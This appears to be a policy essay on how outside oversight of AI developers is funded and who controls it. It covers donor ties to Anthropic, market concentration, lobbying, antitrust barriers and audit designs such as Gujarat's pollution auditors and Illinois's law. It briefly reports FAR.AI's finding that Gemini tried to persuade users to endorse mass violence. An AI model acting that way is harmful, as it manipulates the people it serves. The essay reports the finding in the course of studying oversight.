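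Donations from Anthropic's staff should be less likely to be reclaimed than FTX's. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would take back donations of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry crashed. But a crash would shrink all of these donors' future gifts at the same time.

It would also give charities a reason to care about Anthropic's share price. A finding that cut the company's value by 1% would reduce the founders' pledges by about $378 million. An evaluator that hoped for some of the pledged money would have an interest in good news about Anthropic, even if no donor mentioned the subject. Epoch has a more direct financial interest because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that it will then have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most.

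### Ties between donors and Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but argued that nothing would prevent such influence.

The people behind the three established funders all invested in Anthropic, which their grantees evaluate. Tallinn led the company's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Anthropic's announcement also named Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors. Some of them may since have sold their Anthropic shares or given them away. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, later invested in Apollo as well. Apollo's rules exclude investment from the companies it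 evaluates but don't mention those companies' shareholders.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, is an example of how hard it is to tell whether such ties matter. Tallinn's fund recommended $311,000 for it in 2025, and SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first. But it has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7 out of 5, and Anthropic may rank first because it is the most careful of the companies. Raters with no money from Anthropic's investors could resolve much of the doubt by scoring the same companies on SaferAI's published criteria.

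Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's policy requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but that may not cover the hope of a future donation.

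Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests." The refusal alone can't show this, since a funder with no ties to Anthropic might also doubt that the campaign would work. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* more plausibly argues that the funding arrangement could cause trouble without anyone intending it. If a company's employees become the main funders of its overseers, groups that want to restrict the company may receive less money because the donors sincerely disagree with them.

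Even reporting on these ties depends partly on the same donors. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, which Transformer disclosed in its article.

### Whether donors steer the work

Coefficient openly tries to influence what its grantees do. It helps create organisations that it thinks should exist, and encourages existing ones to bring it bigger plans. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This allows quick decisions, which are useful when AI is changing fast, but a mistaken idea about which risks matter can also spread through the field with few people to question it.

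Tallinn's fund provides unusually direct evidence that an applicant's funding depends on who chooses. Three panels advised on his 2025 grants, and all of them could consider most of the same applicants. The main panel recommended $754,000 for SecureBio, while the panel concerned with freedom recommended nothing. For PIBBSS, a group that supports AI safety researchers, the main panel recommended $12,000 and the freedom panel just over $1 million. The panels may have divided the work, so the figures may exaggerate their disagreement. But an applicant that had to rely on one panel could have received little or nothing.

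Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, asked Coefficient for $1 million and was turned down. Its founder later described the field as having "effectively one big funder". A rejected applicant has a reason to blame the funder, but people who want another grant may avoid criticizing it.

It is harder to show that donors have made evaluators neglect a particular subject. Some of Coefficient's money goes to new work at Epoch on the economics of AI, which developers and insurers have little reason to fund. Smaller donors can also fund subjects that the largest one has missed. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI to test whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI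 reported this to Google, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

Defenders of the large donors say that without them there would be little outside work to steer. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when, Berger recalls, people found the idea very strange. Berger says Redwood and similar groups clearly would not exist without philanthropy, which is probably true. OpenAI turned to Redwood and METR when it needed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A biased choice of subjects was better than no outside work. But this argument justifies the early grants much better than it justifies relying on one donor now that AI has created many other potential donors. Coefficient has called for more funders to correct its blind spots.

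Tallinn's fund is trying to attract other donors with matching pledges, which it pays only if they give too. In the square-root example, a donor with a stake of 0.1 would give 1 to an evaluator that has no other money. If the fund matches the gift in full, the donor gives 2 and the evaluator receives 4. In 2025 the fund offered METR $548,000, of which $428,000 was in matching pledges. An evaluator that can't find other donors loses the match as well, so the method works best for evaluators that are already well known.

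## Whether market concentration helps or corrupts oversight

A few large donors provide most of the philanthropic money for AI evaluators, and a few large companies build most of the leading models. By Olson's reasoning, this concentration could help oversight, because a company with a large market share has a large stake in preventing accidents. But a company that dominates AI also has more to lose from close inspection and more power to resist it.

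### The case for a few large firms

When an accident at one developer drives customers away from the whole industry, a developer with half the market bears 25 times as much of the loss as one with 2%.

A few large firms can also reach agreement more easily. In *collective action*, Olson (2008) imagined an industry with two large firms that benefit equally from anything that helps it. Each gets half the benefit of its own efforts and can see what the other is doing, so both have reason to bargain until they reach the best result for the pair. But Olson was writing about subsidies, tax loopholes and high prices. Two developers can agree to oppose a law requiring a testing laboratory as easily as they can agree to share the cost of one.

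In his later work, Olson wrote about actors with an encompassing interest, a stake in society so large that they gain from the general welfare. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) illustrates the idea with bandits. Roving bandits take everything and leave, so people stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and taxes the same people every year gets more by leaving them a reason to work and protecting them from other bandits. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will spend on public goods until the last dollar spent raises that income by three dollars.

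However, the settled bandit also taxes as heavily as he profitably can. Suppose his revenue is highest at a tax rate of one third. The last dollar he collects then reduces national income by three dollars, which costs him one dollar in tax, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that also earned a third of the national income by working would lose two dollars to collect that dollar, so it would choose a lower rate. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority with a large enough share of earnings would take nothing for itself and provide the ideal level of public goods.

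A dominant AI developer is more like the bandit than the majority, because it earns money from its customers but doesn't bear most of the harm AI might do to them. Its market share also overstates its stake in society. A company with 90% of the AI market but only 2% of national income would gain from lobbying for a favourable rule unless the rule cost the country more than fifty times what the company gained. In Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, Olson compared narrow interest groups to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop, who destroy more than they carry away.

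Dominance may still help by making a company more patient. Olson's bandit protects his subjects only if he expects to stay, and if he cares only about the next year, he will seize whatever he can. A developer that fears losing its lead within months has a similar reason to neglect harms that emerge slowly, while one with a secure lead can look further ahead.

### The case against

The dominant developer is also the company that most needs watching, since its mistakes reach the most people. Some of its profits may depend on practices that inspectors would question, such as designing a chatbot to keep lonely users talking. It can also deny them access. Evaluators who lose access to one of six leading developers can still study the other five, but if a single company made all the leading models, it could end most of their work.

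A large company may also shape the rules. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit, which is now called capture. Stigler took from Olson the point that a small group of producers organises more easily than the consumers who pay for its advantages (ProMarket, 2021).

One of Stigler's examples was the American railways, which were losing freight to trucks in the 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads can hardly explain that difference. But nationally, states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, so the railways were not the only influence on the rules.

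Another ProMarket essay says that Stigler overclaimed. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the claim, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman accepts that a safety rule can do good on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford the required trials much more easily than small ones, and many smaller American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010 raised their costs. Stigler noted that politics sometimes favours small firms. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8%.

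*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained how a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose every AI developer has to buy an annual audit for £10 million. That is 10p per subscriber for a developer with 100 million subscribers, and £10 per subscriber for one with a million. If the small developers have to raise their prices by £10 to survive, the large one might be able to charge £5 more and end up £4.90 ahead on each subscriber. It doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it tried to ruin its rivals by selling below cost.

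This works only if the price rises by more than the large firm's own average cost. If customers would switch to a foreign model that needs no audit, the large developer can't raise its price to cover the audit and has to pay for it itself. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) also points out that a rule can benefit both consumers and some producers. A dominant developer's support for compulsory audits therefore doesn't prove that the audits are bad.

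### A worked example

A simple example can combine these opposing arguments. Suppose a firm has market share f. A programme of oversight would save it 100f in avoided accidents, but would also expose practices that earn it money, at an expected loss of 100f². Before the cost of the programme, the firm gains 100f − 100f², which is 16 for a firm with a fifth of the market, 25 for a firm with half and 9 for a firm with nine tenths.

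Now suppose the programme costs 20.

| Market | Largest firm's gain before paying | All firms' combined gain before paying | Would one firm pay 20 alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms with 20% each | 16 | 80 | No |
| Two firms with 50% each | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| One firm with 90% and one with 10% | 9 | 18 | No |

The five equal firms have the largest combined gain, but they need an agreement to share the cost. Either of the two equal firms would pay alone if it had to, though each would prefer that the other paid. The 90% firm and its small rival wouldn't pay even if they cooperated. With these numbers, only a firm with between about 28% and 72% of the market would pay for the whole programme.

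The peak at one half comes from the assumption that savings rise in proportion to market share while the profits at risk rise with its square. This could happen if a firm with twice the market share made twice as many sales and, having less competition, twice the profit on each. If profit per sale were the same for every firm, the loss might be 60f instead. The gain would then be 40f, which keeps rising with market share.

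The amount of profit at risk matters just as much. If the loss were 50f², the gain would keep rising until a firm had the whole market. If the loss were 200f², the gain would peak at 12.50 for a firm with a quarter of the market, so no firm would pay 20 for oversight, and a firm with more than half of the market would oppose it even if it were free.

The example also assumes that the firm must accept or reject oversight as a whole, but a firm with 90% of the market would prefer to pay for accident tests and fight the inspections that threaten its profits. Developers' voluntary contributions fit this pattern, since they mostly concern accidents and security.

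### How concentrated AI is

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its estimate leaves out consumers, among whom OpenAI's ChatGPT led. The ranking has changed quickly, as Menlo estimated that OpenAI had half of the business market in 2023.

The market for cloud computing, which most developers depend on, is less concentrated. Amazon has 26% of a $168 billion quarterly market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year and Google's rose by three. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, as did Anthropic with 2%.

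All of these shares are well below the 72% at which the firm in the example stops paying. But counting each company separately understates concentration, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A developer's share of sales can also differ from its share of the harm from accidents. For example, a small developer could damage the whole industry if its model helped someone make a weapon.

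### Money for politics and money for oversight

AI companies and their leaders have spent much more on politics than on the joint oversight efforts whose costs are public. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, spent about $26 million. The Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue for fiscal 2025 was $3 million.

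Election spending is even larger. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These figures date from early 2026, so the totals for that year's elections are probably higher.

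Anthropic's single gift was nearly seven times the Forum's annual revenue, and Leading the Future raised more than forty times that revenue. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers, because it leaves out what they spend on their own tests and what each gives directly to outside evaluators. Political money can also support oversight. If Anthropic's $20 million helped pass a law that made every developer pay for audits, it could achieve more than the same sum spent on audits.

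### Developers on opposite sides

Developers disagree about specific bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and let the state sue over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

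The next year California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by complying with federal or European ones. In 2026 the two companies disagreed again, over an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and not acted recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

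David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation. Salop and colleagues propose testing such accusations by asking whether the rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs. SB 53 would do little to raise start-ups' costs because its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It might still have cost some large rivals more than Anthropic, which already published much of what the law requires, but that advantage seems too small to explain Anthropic's support by itself.

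OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to many of the same customers, so their market shares don't explain why they disagree. Their leaders' beliefs about the risks and expectations about which rules will come next probably matter a lot.

### Competition law and joint safety work

Even developers that agree about a danger may hesitate to act on it together, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that courts might treat a joint decision to delay a dangerous model the same way, because it holds back a product. When courts do weigh the benefits, public safety arguments tend to do badly.

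Market concentration makes an agreement between developers easier to reach, but also harder to defend in court. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidance from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the guidance had presumed that many joint projects were lawful if the participants together held no more than 20% of the affected market. Menlo estimated that Anthropic alone had twice that share of business spending on models, so the presumption would have helped small developers work together, but not the large ones whose cooperation matters most.

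Companies can ask the government to review a plan in advance, but this often takes months. The delay matters for problems such as distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation. The Forum's director later testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members had not discussed how to counter it.

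Antitrust law probably isn't the only obstacle to cooperation. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks, and three of them are setting up a standards body together. A company that doesn't want to help its rivals can also use the law as an excuse. A Just Security article by contributors who helped shape a bill on the subject calls antitrust fears a central factor, but acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the perception of legal risk alone can deter cautious companies.

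The two agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and security. Companies would learn from guidance what the federal agencies were likely to challenge, but they could still face private lawsuits and claims under state law. In the similar case of cybersecurity, the agencies said in April 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats, and Congress wrote that protection into law 20 months later.

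Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed similar protection for AI in July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information and help one another with listed dangers, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over AI. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model, provided they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. A company that was sued would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only for security. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

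The bill could matter for proposals to slow AI development because it would reduce the legal risk of companies agreeing to do so. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. The companies would still need a way to check that everyone kept to the agreement.

The European Union has a general exemption from its competition rules instead of a special law for AI. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring wider benefits, share them fairly with consumers and restrict competition no more than they need to. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examined forms of cooperation between AI developers under these rules and suggested ways to reduce the conflicts it found.

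The American bill's list of dangers doesn't include gradual effects on jobs, so companies that wanted to study those together would get no new protection. The bill would also keep notices of agreed delays out of the public record. A delay can protect the public, but it can also let large developers earn more from their existing models, and outsiders would have to rely on the Justice Department to tell the difference.

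## Ways to separate payment from control

Developers have much of the money, data and access needed to oversee AI, but they have reasons to keep oversight away from some subjects. A law or contract could require them to pay for oversight while someone else makes the decisions. Governments have tried this with factories and drugs, but they have also let an aircraft maker supply its own inspectors.

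Control over an inspection depends on who sets the fee, who picks the examiner, who decides what the examiner looks for and by when, who owns the results, and who can end the arrangement. A payer that gives up one of these powers can still bias the work through another. For example, a company that can't choose its examiner might offer a fee that covers only two days' work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

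The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

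The economists then ran an experiment with 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed several things at once for the other 233. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was higher than plants usually paid, enough to cover the cost of taking real readings. Engineers repeated about a fifth of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

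Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were much more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest people. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties.

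Re-checking only some audits can be enough to deter auditors from lying. If an auditor gains 5 units from a false pass and has a one in five chance of being re-checked, any penalty above 25 units means the auditor loses on average by lying.

The experiment is strong evidence that who hires and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. It is weaker evidence about which changes to copy, because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of them together. The auditors could also measure a physical quantity and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI tests are similar, since a second evaluator can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model. But nobody can re-measure a judgement that a company's managers ignore warnings. A re-check can also miss what an evaluator leaves out, and METR's account of dropping some unflattering claims suggests that omissions are a bigger danger in AI than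 invented numbers.

Random assignment also works best with many examiners and many clients. There are so few leading AI developers that an evaluator that embarrasses one may soon need its cooperation again, no matter who assigns the work. In the experiment, the regulator chose which pollutants to measure under both systems, so the results can't show whether independent auditors would examine subjects that payers neglect.

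### Fees for reviewing drugs

American drug companies help pay for the government's review of their own products. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company that applies to sell a new drug pays a fee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company can't choose its reviewer and owes the fee even if the agency rejects the drug. In recent years industry fees have supplied nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two thirds of its spending on human drugs.

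In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to decide most applications by a deadline. The fees paid for more reviewers, and decisions came faster. The US General Accounting Office found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs approved in the last two months before those deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. If the usual rate were 2 in 100, the rate for these drugs would be about 10 in 100. FDA staff disputed the data and the researchers corrected some of it, but a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and others also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. The deadlines might not have caused the whole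 difference, because drugs with difficult applications may take longest to review and be riskier anyway.

The fee system also got drugs to patients sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that this saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of no more than 56,000. The fees were probably worth having, even if the deadlines let some dangerous drugs through.

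Drug companies influence those deadlines because the fees expire every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry before Congress renews the fees. For the first ten years, the law also let the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing applications, not on tracking side effects after approval. Similarly, a compulsory fee that paid only for testing AI models before release would not fund work to measure the models' effects on jobs, even if the testers were independent.

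### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve their employer's work on the agency's behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has selected, paid and managed its own employees in this role, under FAA supervision. They checked much of the 737 MAX, which Boeing was rushing to finish because its rival Airbus was already selling a more efficient plane. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

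A congressional investigation found that at least four of these employees knew about a simulator test but did not tell the FAA. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the MCAS software and considered the result catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA had also let Boeing approve a safety assessment that covered MCAS, and the FAA's own engineers did not fully understand how powerful the software had become.

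One failure doesn't show how often delegation fails, and American air travel became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. The agency would also struggle to hire enough experts to check everything itself. In December 2020 Congress gave it power to approve each employee whom a company selects as an inspector. But a supervisor also has to know enough to notice when inspectors leave something out. A government that accepted AI developers' own test results would have the same problem, especially if its testing centre had few staff.

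### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois has a new law requiring audits of AI developers, evaluators have written conditions for their own work, and several researchers have proposed pooled funds. These approaches divide control very differently.

| Decision | Illinois law | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Compulsory pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the fee | Developer and auditor | Developer and evaluator | A public body approves it |
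| Who picks the examiner | Developer | Developer | The fund |
| Who sets the questions | The law and the developer's own safety framework | Mainly the evaluator | Lawmakers and standards bodies |
| Who controls the results | Developer publishes a redacted report | Evaluator, after removing sensitive details | Developer cannot suppress them |
| Who can end the arrangement | Developer can change auditors but must have one | Developer | The legislature |

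Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that, from 1 January 2028, any company that develops the largest models and has annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that doesn't can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

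Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the audit's result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they keep the main feature of Gujarat's old system, which is that the audited company chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year. An auditor therefore knows that a harsh report may lose it the client.

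The developer also writes much of what the auditor checks. The law lists topics that a safety framework must cover, such as how the company identifies dangerous abilities, but the company sets its own thresholds. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. The framework also deals only with catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, so it doesn't cover harms such as a slow fall in hiring.

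The auditor should at least have broad access to the developer's materials. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before final passage, gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents. It also let developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises. But the state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report, whereas Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' readings.

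Illinois can also charge large developers fees to pay for administering the law. If the legislature let officials spend some of that money on repeating a sample of audits, it would add one of the safeguards from Gujarat without changing who hires the auditors.

### Conditions written by evaluators

Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on standards for their work, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers access to models, payments that depend on results, and recusal from assessments because of a conflict of interest. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need enough computing power and time, and they need to be able to ask a model open-ended questions. They should also decide their own methods and how to present their results. In 2026 the Forum added conditions for evaluators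 who work inside a developer, including full editorial control and no significant commercial ties, Charnock and colleagues report.

The biosecurity group SecureBio has published how it applies AEF-1. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which assessments were paid for. A developer can have confidential information removed before publication, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio also keeps some test tasks to itself. If a model does much better on the tasks that others have seen, its developer may have trained it on those tasks.

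Evaluators can adopt these conditions without waiting for a law, and the conditions deal well with methods and publication. But they don't oblige a developer to invite any evaluator. A developer that dislikes the conditions can look for a less demanding evaluator, so each evaluator is under pressure to accept worse terms rather than lose access. Even METR accepted OpenAI's broad right to redact its 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack.

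### Levies and pooled funds

With a pooled fund, developers pay into a common pot and somebody else spends it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. The money for assessments would grow with the industry's investment.

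The plan relied on companies agreeing to pay, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with the Forum's AI Safety Fund as the precedent. The Forum later took over the AI Safety Fund, which shows how easily payers can regain control.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* instead proposes a compulsory fund. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect fees and assign work. Evaluators would submit plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among those that are good enough. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict but couldn't pick a friendlier one. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for finding more failures.

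The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block the repeats. This comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. The paper proposes extending evaluation to AI products in use, such as a tutoring program in a school, so its scheme would cover more everyday harms than the Illinois law. Its authors work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could gain from a new source of money, but the design would limit evaluators' power to choose their clients.

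The paper's precedents are encouraging but incomplete. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from car makers and the US government, and keeps its sponsors out of its scientific reviews. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that confirmed a link between fine particles and early death, which was inconvenient for the car makers. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta for more.

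A pooled fund can also concentrate control. If one administrator chose every evaluator, that administrator's mistaken view of which risks matter could affect the whole field, as a dominant donor's could. Brundage and colleagues list several other options, including payment by insurers or large businesses that use AI, but don't yet recommend any because there is so little evidence. A regulator could gather more evidence through a trial in which it assigned evaluators to some assessments at random, let developers choose them for the rest, and had a second team repeat a sample of both.

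### When the payers can lobby

A legislature has to pass a compulsory fee and keep it in place, and the companies that pay the fee can lobby that legislature. When Pritzker explained why Congress had not passed a similar law, he said many people in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He is a Democrat criticising a Republican government, but the AI industry's spending on elections makes the worry reasonable.

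Suppose six developers each pay a fee of 10 a year, and a campaign that was certain to abolish it would cost 40. Over ten years each developer would save 100, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. This makes the developers a privileged group when it comes to abolishing the fee, while the citizens who benefit from the oversight are a latent group.

Something similar nearly happened to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies and is funded by compulsory fees. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the provision. A federal law could likewise override Illinois's audits, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

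Illinois passed its law despite that opposition, so lobbying doesn't always succeed. A compulsory fee is also harder to escape than a grant, because a company can quietly decline to renew a grant but has to persuade a majority of legislators to repeal a law, usually in public. Legislators can make escape harder still by writing the fee formula into the law, collecting the money in advance and giving the fund a reserve. They could also leave out an expiry date, so that payers don't get a regular chance to renegotiate.

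Fees last longest when the companies paying them want to keep them. Drug companies support renewing the fees they pay to regulators because the money gets them faster decisions. AI developers might support a fee that paid for one widely accepted audit in place of several state ones. They would have little reason to defend a fee that paid for research into job losses, so funding for that research may be more secure if governments provide it from general taxes.
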